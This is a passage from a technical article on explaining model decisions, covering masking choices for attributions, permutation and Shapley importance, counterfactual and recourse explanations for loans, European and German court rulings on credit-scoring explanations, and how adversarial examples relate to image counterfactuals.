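|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or the dataset's mean colour | The effect of a flat patch of that colour | The patch's colour and edges can act as evidence |
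| Blur | The effect of losing fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours remain |
| Values from other examples | The average effect of swapping in someone else's value | Impossible combinations |
| Dropped tokens | The effect of running a transformer on fewer patches | Works only for transformers |
| Inpainting by a generator | The effect of whatever the generator expects there | The generator may put the evidence back |

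Black is popular because inputs near zero seem neutral for a simple model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that the choice is still arbitrary when the model adds constants to its inputs or when only part of the image is black. They also tried blur, but could still roughly tell what many photographs showed after blurring the whole image. A low score for a blurred region may therefore mean only that the classifier doesn't need the detail that blurring removes.

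SHAP's standard choice is to swap in values from other examples. This avoids picking a single colour, but it can combine values that don't belong together. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data in which a person whose marital status is "never married" receives the relationship "husband" from someone else's record.

Dropping tokens comes closest to removing part of an input without putting anything in its place. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an auditor can delete some and run the network on the rest. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could still respond to the shape of the gap. The auditor must also either keep or drop each patch whole, so this method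 can't use the gradual masks that gradient descent adjusts.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar picture?

The main objection to most replacements is that the altered input lies off the data manifold, where training did not constrain the network. If the score falls after masking, the cause may be partly the lost evidence and partly the network extrapolating to a kind of image it was never trained on, and the two effects can't be separated from the score alone. An audit built on such unnatural inputs can therefore mislead about how the model behaves on real ones.

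Jain and colleagues measured this effect, which they call missingness bias, on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels at random, most salient first or least salient first. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, they dropped the corresponding tokens.

ResNet-50 soon changed its labels as patches were blacked out, even when the least salient ones went first. Many of the new labels described the mask. With half of each image blacked out at random, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original label far longer, and when it switched, the new label was usually related, such as "sea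 slug" for a picture of a flatworm. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar cases, in which ResNet-50 misclassifies masked images that transformers still classify correctly.

Token dropping explains only part of this difference. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too, it still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens. For ResNet-50, filling the patches with the mean colour or random colours was about as bad as using black. Blur and very large patches both reduced the bias.

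The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The patches agreed only slightly more than random patches would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so this agreement isn't evidence that they were correct.

A second test blacked out the top-ranked patches and counted how many labels changed. For ResNet-50, the count was almost the same whether the ranking came from the network's own explanation, another network's explanation or a random number generator. This is weak evidence against the explanations. Black patches change the labels wherever they are, so even a good explanation could not have scored much better than a random ranking. The comparison of colours is stronger evidence.

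### Why shuffling correlated features can mislead

A common way to remove a feature from tabular data is to shuffle its column, so that each row receives the value from a random other row, and measure how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against this when features are correlated. For example, if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant as often as women, and the model is then tested on those rows.

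Consider two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1 equally often and nearly always agree. The target $y$ equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ has no effect on it. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns to predict $y$. Both features separate the training data almost equally well, so suppose half the trees use $x_1$ and half use $x_2$. The forest is right whenever the features agree, but outputs 0.5 when they differ.

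Shuffling $x_2$ makes the features differ in about half the rows. In those rows the forest is off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25, so the average error grows by about 0.125. Shuffling $x_1$ has the same effect, so the two features appear equally important. Shuffling the inputs of the true rule $y = x_1$ instead increases the error by 0.5 for $x_1$ and by 0 for $x_2$.

The score of 0.125 for $x_2$ is wrong as a description of the world but not entirely wrong as a description of the forest, because half the trees use $x_2$. This is a problem for an auditor because nearly all of the score comes from rows in which the features disagree, and the forest will almost never receive such rows in practice.

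Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern in simulations with ten features and 2,000 rows, repeated 50 times. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above three others with the same true effect, and often above one with a larger effect. Linear models ranked the features correctly, because a straight line fitted to the data continues in the same way outside it.

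Linear models lose this protection once they include products of features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to 506 records of Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars. The model predicted 6.0 for a house whose true price was 8.8, but SHAP gave the property tax rate alone an attribution of 448. To compute it, SHAP had run the model on combinations of features so unrealistic that one predicted price was −1,000. A random forest was much less affected, because its predictions are averages of prices in the training data and so stay within the range of those prices.

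One remedy is to restrict the shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back, after a transformation that keeps every value within the observed range. This lowered the importance of one zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72. Knockoffs, another way of generating realistic values, lowered it only to 54, so the measured importance still depends heavily on how one models the relations between features.

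Another remedy is to train a new model without the feature and compare its error with the original model's. Hooker and Mentch note that both remedies take extra computation and give correlated features low scores, since each can stand in for the other. The same effect gave each dog an occlusion score of 0.

### Filling the gap with a generator

For images, a generator can paint something plausible into the gap. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the score without region $r$ as an average over plausible contents of that region:

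$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\bigr].$$

Here $c$ is the class, $x_{\setminus r}$ is the visible part of the image, and the generator supplies samples of the hidden part $x_r$. Their method, FIDO, is a version of the preservation game with generated fills:

1. Give every pixel a probability of 0.5 of staying visible.
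2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities.
3. Let the generator fill in the hidden pixels of each masked image.
4. Run the target model on the results, and compute a loss that falls when the class score is high and few original pixels remain.
5. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent and repeat, for 300 batches in total.

The final probabilities form the heat map. One image took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Chang and colleagues also tried the deletion game, but it produced more artefacts. They suspect that the search is too easy, because a fill can lower the score by raising the score of any of the 999 other classes, much as an adversarial example does.

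FIDO's evaluation used ResNet and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure crops the image to the box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges the crop and classifies it. The score is lower, and better, when the box is smaller and the class probability is higher. FIDO scored −0.02 when a GAN filled the removed part, and 0.73 to 0.84 when the fill was random colours, blur or the mean colour. Boxes drawn by people scored 0.39. However, the GAN version was worse at outlining the labelled object, failing on 57.0% of images, compared with 50.8% to 53.1% for the simpler fills and 46.9% for a box always placed in the centre.

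The two results are compatible because the pixels that are enough for a classification don't have to cover the object. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the map highlighted part of the surrounding net. FIDO is therefore better at finding compact evidence than at locating objects.

Filling the removed region with a generator also changes what the attribution measures. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by their wheels, and the auditor hides one wheel. A good generator uses the rest of the car to fill in a new wheel, so the classifier's score stays high and the wheel gets an attribution near zero. The attribution now measures what the region adds to its surroundings, which can be very little even when the classifier relies on that region. Chang and colleagues expected their method to improve as generators did. Better generators do leave fewer artefacts, but they are also better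 at restoring the evidence the auditor meant to remove.

### Shapley values that stay on the data manifold

The same idea works for Shapley values. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of defining the payoff $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are visible:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

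The first fills the hidden features $\bar S$ with values from random other examples. The second uses only values that fit the visible features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, and say that how $v$ is defined is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

The second definition can credit a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a lending model outputs 1 for applicants with a full-time job and 0 for everyone else. Half the applicants are men, and 90% of the men and 10% of the women have full-time jobs. The applicant whose result we want to explain is a man with a full-time job.

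| Visible features | $v_{\text{off}}$ | $v_{\text{on}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job | 1 | 1 |
| Sex | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the first definition, job gets 0.5 and sex gets 0. With the second, revealing sex first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, and revealing it after job adds nothing. The Shapley value of sex is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2, and job gets the remaining 0.3.

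Frye and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on the sex field. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the standard Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks. A developer could use standard Shapley values to make a biased model look unbiased.

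Frye and colleagues also tested outlier detection on synthetic data with 20 features, in which outliers differed from normal cases in the first five. The detector was always right. Standard Shapley values failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold values failed far less often, but the researchers knew the exact distribution of this data, and an auditor of a real system does not know the distribution of theirs.

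Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite side and argue that the first definition is the right way to drop a feature. They base this on Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. Setting the sex field to another value has no effect on the lending model's output, so the field's attribution should be zero.

The on-manifold definition has two further drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that computing the values exactly requires $2^d$ distributions for $d$ features, so users have to approximate them, for example with a generative model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also notes that changing how a model behaves outside the data distribution does not change its explanation. An auditor relying on these explanations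 would therefore miss a fault that appears only when next year's applicants differ from last year's.

The choice depends on the purpose of the audit. The auditor needs the first definition to find out whether the program reads the sex field. The second is more useful for finding out whether the program's decisions carry information about sex, perhaps through a stand-in such as employment, but a high value does not show that the program reads the field.

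### Training or recalibrating the model for masked inputs

Another approach is to train the model on masked images rather than make the inputs more natural. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of its training images blacked out at random. The retrained network kept its original predictions until much more of the image was masked, and its LIME explanations did better than random ones. The transformer behaved much the same with or without this training. But retraining replaces the model being audited, so this approach suits developers, who can deploy the retrained network, better than outside auditors.

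ReCalX, the method of Decker and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and only adjusts the temperature to the level of masking. The theory behind it concerns the predictive power of a set of features, meaning how much the model's average loss falls when those features become visible. If the fully hidden input is the same for every example, then for the usual cross-entropy loss

$$\text{predictive power} = \text{baseline bias} + \text{information} - \text{calibration error}.$$

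The baseline bias measures how far the output for the fully hidden input is from the true class frequencies. The information term measures how much the output for the partly visible input reveals about the label. If the baseline bias is zero and the calibration error is 0.42, a region that contributes 0.3 units of information appears harmful.

An error of that size is realistic. Decker and colleagues measured calibration at different levels of masking and found a maximum error of 0.418 for ResNet50 and 0.262 for a vision transformer when they replaced pixels with zeros. Ordinary recalibration, which fits one temperature on intact images, raised the transformer's error to 0.306. ReCalX reduced the error to 0.013 for ResNet50 and 0.008 for the transformer. Fitting it took 200 validation images, with ten masked versions of each per masking level. With blur instead of zeros, the transformer's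 maximum error was only 0.037, but ResNet50's was still 0.416.

The gains in the explanations were smaller. On an electricity dataset, removing the three features ReCalX ranked highest and retraining the model raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking. In an earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), Decker, Tresp and Buettner report that the rank correlation between Shapley values and human attention maps rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet. The share of positive attribution inside the labelled object's box rose only from 36% to 38%.

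None of these tests directly shows that the explanation describes the original model better. Retraining tests how useful the features are to a new model, and an accurate explanation of a classifier that relies on the background should not match human attention. ReCalX keeps the ranking of the classes, so a half-masked flatworm that ResNet-50 labels "crossword puzzle" will keep that label with a different confidence.

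### A procedure for choosing a fill

No replacement is neutral, so an auditor should test how much the choice matters:

1. Run the model on a fully hidden input for each fill under consideration. A confident prediction means that the fill itself acts as evidence.
2. Hide patches that should be irrelevant, such as random pieces of background. If the label often changes, the fall in score for an important region will be hard to interpret.
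3. Compute the attributions with at least two fills that have different weaknesses, such as the mean colour and inpainting. For a transformer, dropped tokens are a good third option.
4. Repeat each computation with the same fill and new random masks.
5. Report the regions that rank highly with every fill, and name the fills. If the ranking changes with the fill by more than it varies between repeated runs, treat the change as a finding about the fill and not about the model.

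## Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

Attribution methods score the parts of an input. Someone whose bank has just refused a loan may want a more direct answer, and a counterfactual gives one by describing what would have to be different for the bank to say yes. To find a counterfactual, the auditor has to choose how to measure closeness to the original input. They don't have to choose a fill, because the search doesn't remove anything, but the measure of closeness can change the answer as much as a fill can.

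### Trading distance against the decision

Training a network holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce an error. Wachter and colleagues turn this around, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the model's output, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a distance. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the original. When $\lambda$ is small, the cheapest solution stays close to $x$ and leaves the decision unchanged. In practice the search therefore raises $\lambda$ step by step:

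1. Start from a random $x'$ and a small $\lambda$.
2. Adjust $x'$ by gradient descent until the sum stops falling.
3. If the output is still too far from $y'$, raise $\lambda$ and go back to step 2.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The restarts reduce the risk of ending at a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser that could train the network could also run the search.

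A small lending model shows the effect of $\lambda$. Its logit is

$$z = 0.4 \times \text{income} - 0.6 \times \text{missed payments} - 1.0,$$

with income in units of €10,000, and the bank approves a loan when the logit is positive. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments has a logit of −1.0, so the bank refuses. Let the desired logit be 0.1, just on the approval side, and let $d$ be the squared Euclidean distance. For a model this simple, the best $x'$ has a logit of exactly $0.1 - 1.1/(1 + 0.52\lambda)$. That is −0.62 for $\lambda = 1$, −0.08 for $\lambda = 10$ and 0.004 for $\lambda = 20$, so the decision flips when $\lambda$ passes about 19.2. With a desired logit of 0, it would never flip, because the logit would creep towards 0 without crossing it.

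Papers differ in which term $\lambda$ multiplies. Kirilenko and colleagues apply it to the distance rather than to the classification loss, so the search has to lower $\lambda$ to flip the decision.

### Several ways to get the same loan

As $\lambda$ grows, the solution approaches the point on the decision boundary nearest to the applicant. For a linear model with weights $w$, the move to that point is

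$$\delta = -\frac{z}{\|w\|^2}\,w = \frac{1.0}{0.52}\,(0.4,\,-0.6) \approx (+0.77,\,-1.15).$$

The applicant would need to earn €37,700 and have missed 0.85 payments, which no one can do. Other changes also reach the boundary or cross it:

| Altered application | Logit | Euclidean distance | Inputs changed | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €37,700, 0.85 missed payments | 0 | 1.39 | 2 | Payments come in whole numbers |
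| €40,000, one missed payment | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | Needs a raise and a better record |
| €30,000, no missed payments | +0.2 | 2.00 | 1 | Nobody can undo a missed payment |
| €55,000, two missed payments | 0 | 2.50 | 1 | Needs a raise of 83% |

Where the logit is 0, one more euro of income is enough for approval. All four are then valid, meaning that they get the desired decision. Besides validity and closeness, researchers want an explanation to be sparse and feasible. A sparse explanation changes few inputs, which makes it easier to state and remember. A feasible one describes an application that could really occur and that the applicant could achieve. The nearest of the four is neither sparse nor feasible, which illustrates why researchers add these criteria.

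In the table's distances, €10,000 of income counts as much as one missed payment only because income is measured in units of €10,000. If the bank recorded income in euros, a single euro would count as much as a missed payment, and the nearest counterfactual would leave income unchanged and remove 1.67 missed payments.

Wachter and colleagues suggest a distance that doesn't depend on the units:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

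$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people's values for input $k$ typically lie from the median, so an input that varies widely in the population can change a lot while adding little to the total distance. Summing absolute rather than squared differences favours sparse answers, which change few inputs. In a linear model, the solution with the smallest distance puts the whole change into the input that moves the logit most per unit of distance.

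This distance still depends on whose data the auditor uses. Suppose the MAD is €10,000 for income and one missed payment for the payment record. Changing income by one MAD then moves the logit by 0.4, while changing missed payments by one MAD moves it by 0.6, so the search changes the payment record. At a bank whose customers' incomes vary twice as much, changing income by one MAD moves the logit by 0.8, so the search changes income instead. The same applicant would therefore get different explanations from two banks that use the same formula. If more than half of the customers have never missed a payment, the MAD for that input is zero and the distance is undefined.

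Wachter and colleagues showed the effect of the choice of distance using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their score on the LSAT admission test and their race. For five students, they searched for the changes that would give an average predicted grade. With the plain squared distance, the search barely changed the LSAT scores, which have a wide range, and changed grade-point averages instead, in one case from 2.7 to 8.4 and in another from 3.7 to −1.6. With the MAD-weighted distance, all five grade-point averages stayed the same and the LSAT scores moved to between 32.4 and 35.8.

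The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactual changed race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for these students depended on race. For the three white students, the same network produced counterfactuals that left race unchanged. A counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is therefore no evidence that the model ignores it, and Wachter and colleagues recommend using statistics over many decisions to find systematic bias.

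People who differ only slightly can also get different advice. Suppose the lender measures distance by adding up absolute differences, again counting €10,000 of income as one missed payment, and considers only whole numbers of missed payments. For an applicant with an income of €29,000 and two missed payments, the closest approval is a clean record at the same income, at a distance of 2.0. For an applicant with €31,000 and two missed payments, it is one missed payment and €9,000 more income, at a distance of 1.9. Kirilenko and colleagues report that research on tabular data has found this kind of instability, where slight changes to the input drastically alter the counterfactual. They consider it an open question whether methods based on generators are more stable.

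### Offering a set of counterfactuals

A decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, so showing only one can mislead. It may change only a fact that the applicant can't change, even though another counterfactual changes something they can. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the different local minima found by the random restarts as a varied set, but restarts don't guarantee variety.

DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan introduced in 2020, makes variety part of the objective. It searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ at once:

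$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \ell\bigl(f(c_i), y'\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

The first two terms reward the right decision and closeness to the original. The determinant of $K$ is near 0 when two counterfactuals are almost the same and near 1 when all of them are far apart. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. In the loan example, incomes of €55,000 and €56,000 with the same payment record are 0.1 apart and give a determinant of 0.17. A counterfactual with an income of €55,000 and another with the old income but a clean record are 4.5 apart and give 0.97. Users can also set which inputs DiCE may change and within what range.

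Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, trace the case for offering sets of counterfactuals to the Rashomon effect, in which one outcome has several valid but conflicting explanations. For example, a lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant "your income was too low" or "you missed two payments." Kirilenko and colleagues warn that a long list can overwhelm people and lead them to contradictory interpretations. Someone therefore has to choose which three or four explanations to show, and this is usually the lender.

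### Changes a person can make

Research on recourse studies whether people can get a better decision by changing things they control. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu treat this as a search over a list of permitted actions for each input. For a linear model, integer programming finds the easiest combination of actions that changes the decision, or proves that no combination does.

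Suppose the applicant can raise their income by at most 20%, to €36,000, and missed payments stay on the record for some years. The best logit they can reach today is −0.76, so they have no recourse, although the counterfactuals in the table are all still valid. With an income of €36,000, the logit rises to −0.16 when one missed payment expires and to +0.44 when both have expired, so the applicant should wait until then.

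In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that counterfactual advice relies on assumptions that lenders rarely state. Their criticism also covers the lists of main reasons that US credit law requires lenders to give after a refusal. The assumptions are easiest to see in the advice "earn €55,000":

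- The change corresponds to a clear action. The applicant might have to change jobs to earn that much, and a model that also considers time with the current employer could then lower their score.
- The training data supply a fair exchange rate between inputs. How much incomes vary among customers says little about how hard a raise is for this applicant.
- The advice affects nothing else in the person's life. A second job might secure the loan but leave no time to care for a parent.
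- The model stays the same, higher values are always at least as good, and the answer is a plain yes or no. By the time the applicant earns €55,000, the bank may have retrained the model, or it may approve the loan at a punishing interest rate.

Some of these problems have technical remedies, such as asking applicants what they can change or promising to honour the advice for a year. Barocas and colleagues raise a problem of power that is harder to fix. A lender that picks one explanation from many valid ones can steer applicants towards changes that suit the lender.

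More complete explanations also reveal more of the model. An applicant who learns that an income of €55,000 is enough with two missed payments and €40,000 with one can work out that each missed payment raises the required income by €15,000. In a linear model with two inputs, these two thresholds determine the whole decision boundary.

Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores causal links between inputs, but defend this partly by noting that people can also use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If the bank wrongly recorded two missed payments, the applicant can learn from the counterfactual "with no missed payments, you would have got the loan" that the error mattered. Correcting a record changes one input and leaves the others alone, so ignoring causal links is right in this case. The assumptions that Barocas and colleagues criticise matter mainly when people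 use the explanation as advice.

### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. They suggested that companies could offer counterfactuals anyway, without revealing how their models work.

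The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the regulation more generously on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already found that the company failed to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The company had told her only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

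The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. A detailed account of every step is not enough either.

The court also wrote in paragraph 62 of the judgment, which datenrecht.ch reproduces in translation, that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the bank could say that it would have approved the same application with an income above €55,000. Paragraph 62 makes this one acceptable way to explain a profile, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, presents it as a requirement. The paragraph doesn't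 specify which data to vary, by how much, or whether the person must be able to achieve the change.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. National law may not impose a blanket rule denying access to such information.

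German courts have since had to apply these principles to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. In September 2026, Janal, in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026), criticised the civil courts for mostly continuing as before. On 21 October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals and that the cases went back to a court in Dresden, partly because two of the claimants' requests were too vague. But the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim of trade secrecy and held that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other.

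An explanation of weights is closer to an attribution than to a counterfactual. It could show the applicant that missed payments lowered the logit by 1.2, but not that another €25,000 of income would have reversed the decision. A counterfactual gives that threshold but not the weights, so a person who wants to contest a decision may need both.

Germany also has a new rule on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026. *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by the country's data protection authorities, describes it as a further exception to the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions. Anyone who computes scores still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data.

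### Why the same search fools image classifiers

For the lending model, a small change to both inputs has a small effect. If income ranges up to €100,000 and missed payments up to ten, changing each by 1/255 of its range moves the logit by at most 0.04. Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up over many more inputs.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Let each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, one grey level. Suppose that near this photograph the logit behaves like a weighted sum of these numbers, with a mean absolute weight of 0.001. Changing one number all the way from 0 to 1 would then typically move the logit by only 0.001. Now raise every number that has a positive weight by one grey level and lower every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. The effects all add up:

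$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59.$$

Moving every number in the image by one grey level, each in the direction that raises the logit, is enough to take the logit from −0.3 to +0.29 and reverse the decision, although no viewer would notice the difference. If the directions were random instead and all weights had the same size, most of the effects would cancel, and the logit would typically move by about 0.0015.

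The altered photograph is a Euclidean distance of 1.52 from the original, less than the 1.73 that results from turning a single pixel from black to white. A search that correctly minimises this distance will therefore add an invisible pattern to the whole image before it changes anything a person could name, and the result is an adversarial example.

Requiring sparse changes doesn't solve the problem, because the search may then alter a few scattered pixels. Jiawei Su, Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that changing one pixel can be enough to fool a classifier. Requiring sparsity also excludes some informative changes. Goldwasser and Hooker give the example of a change in lighting, which alters nearly every pixel but which people perceive as a single change.

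### Do counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ?

Wachter and colleagues recognised from the start that counterfactual explanations overlap with adversarial attacks. DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and they call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw two problems with using such attacks as explanations: the usual distance measures favour small changes to many inputs, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They thought a counterfactual should come from a world that is possible as well as close, and that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactual explanations for images.

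In *Semantics and Explanation* (2020), Kieran Browne and Ben Swift doubt that a better distance measure or an appeal to possible worlds can separate explanatory changes from adversarial ones. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises Browne and Swift's alternative as a "semantic divide". A change explains a decision if it affects features that people understand, such as a wheel or a smile, and it is adversarial if it affects only low-level pixel patterns.

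Freiesleben, by contrast, calls a small change adversarial only if the new label is wrong, whether or not people can make sense of the change.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the algorithms rather than the definitions. They identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be. For a linear model, DeepFool's step to the boundary is $-z\,w/\|w\|^2$, the same formula that gave the loan applicant changes of +0.77 and −1.15.

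These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Pawelczyk and colleagues compare how the methods search, while the others compare what the results mean. But some cases are still classified differently under the different definitions. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a melanoma "malignant" but switches to "benign" when someone erases a few brown spots from the skin around it. The lesion is still a melanoma, so the new label is wrong, and the edited photograph is an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition if the edit is small enough. Browne and Swift would count it as an explanation, because anyone can see and name the spots. An auditor would want to report it either way, because it shows that the classifier relies on something outside the lesion.

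Freiesleben's definition is also hard to apply to loans. Whether "approve" is the wrong label for the applicant with €55,000 depends on whether that person would repay, which we can't check because the applicant is hypothetical. The weakness of Browne and Swift's criterion is that it depends on what people find meaningful. A texture that looks like noise to most viewers may be a familiar sign to a pathologist.

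Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that realism is not enough, since adversarial examples also exist among realistic images, but they disagree about distance. They argue that pixel distances fail because they don't match human perception, and that distances based on an ordinary classifier's features fail because those features are easy to fool. They instead use the internal features of networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which track visible changes better. With this distance, they report, the search produces meaningful counterfactuals for ordinary classifiers.

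An adversarial example reverses a decision with an invisible change to the image. It is accurate as a description of the target model, whose output does depend on that pattern of grey levels, and it is useful to an engineer testing how easily the classifier breaks. But it gives a patient or doctor who asks why the label was "malignant" no reason they could check against the photograph.

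## Searching for image counterfactuals inside a generator

A search that can change every pixel freely tends to produce a pattern too faint to see. A generator limits the search to images it can produce. The auditor adjusts the latent code $z$, the generator $g$ turns the code into an image, and the target model $f$ classifies the image. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Backpropagation through $f$ gives the effect of each pixel on the decision, and continuing through $g$ gives the effect of each number in $z$.

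A rough calculation shows why this helps. In the photograph with 150,528 numbers, changing every number by one grey level was enough to move the logit by 0.59. Suppose a generator has 512 latent numbers, as StyleGAN does, and the patterns they add to the image are unrelated to the classifier's weights. Among changes of the same Euclidean size, the most effective one the generator can make moves the logit by only about

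$$0.59 \times \sqrt{512/150{,}528} \approx 0.034.$$

The change would have to be 17 times as large to move the logit by 0.59, and people would be much more likely to notice it. Real generators offer less protection, because some of their patterns match what the classifier responds to.

### Gradient descent on the latent code

REVISE, which Shalmali Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the objective of Wachter and colleagues to latent codes. As Zaher and colleagues write it, the search minimises

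$$d(x, g(z)) + \lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(g(z)), y'\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $d$ a distance, and $\ell$ a classification loss that is small when the target model gives the desired class $y'$ a high probability. The search has four steps:

1. Encode the photograph to get a starting code.
2. Generate an image from the code, run the target model on it, and compute both terms.
3. Backpropagate to the code and move it a small step in the direction that lowers the sum.
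4. Repeat until the label changes, raising $\lambda$ if necessary.

Joshi and colleagues developed REVISE for tabular data, with a VAE as the generator. For photographs, measuring distance in pixels brings back part of the earlier problem. Turning a cat's head slightly changes thousands of pixels by a lot, while faintly altering the texture of its fur changes them very little, so minimizing the distance favors altering the texture.

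In 2024, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues dropped the distance term and used only the classification loss:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\,\ell\bigl(f(g(z)), y'\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The formula has no term that keeps the image close to the original photograph, so the result resembles the photograph only if the search starts from the photograph's code and stops soon after the label changes. If the search continues, the classifier's confidence in the new label rises and the image keeps changing.

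### A classifier that needs no search

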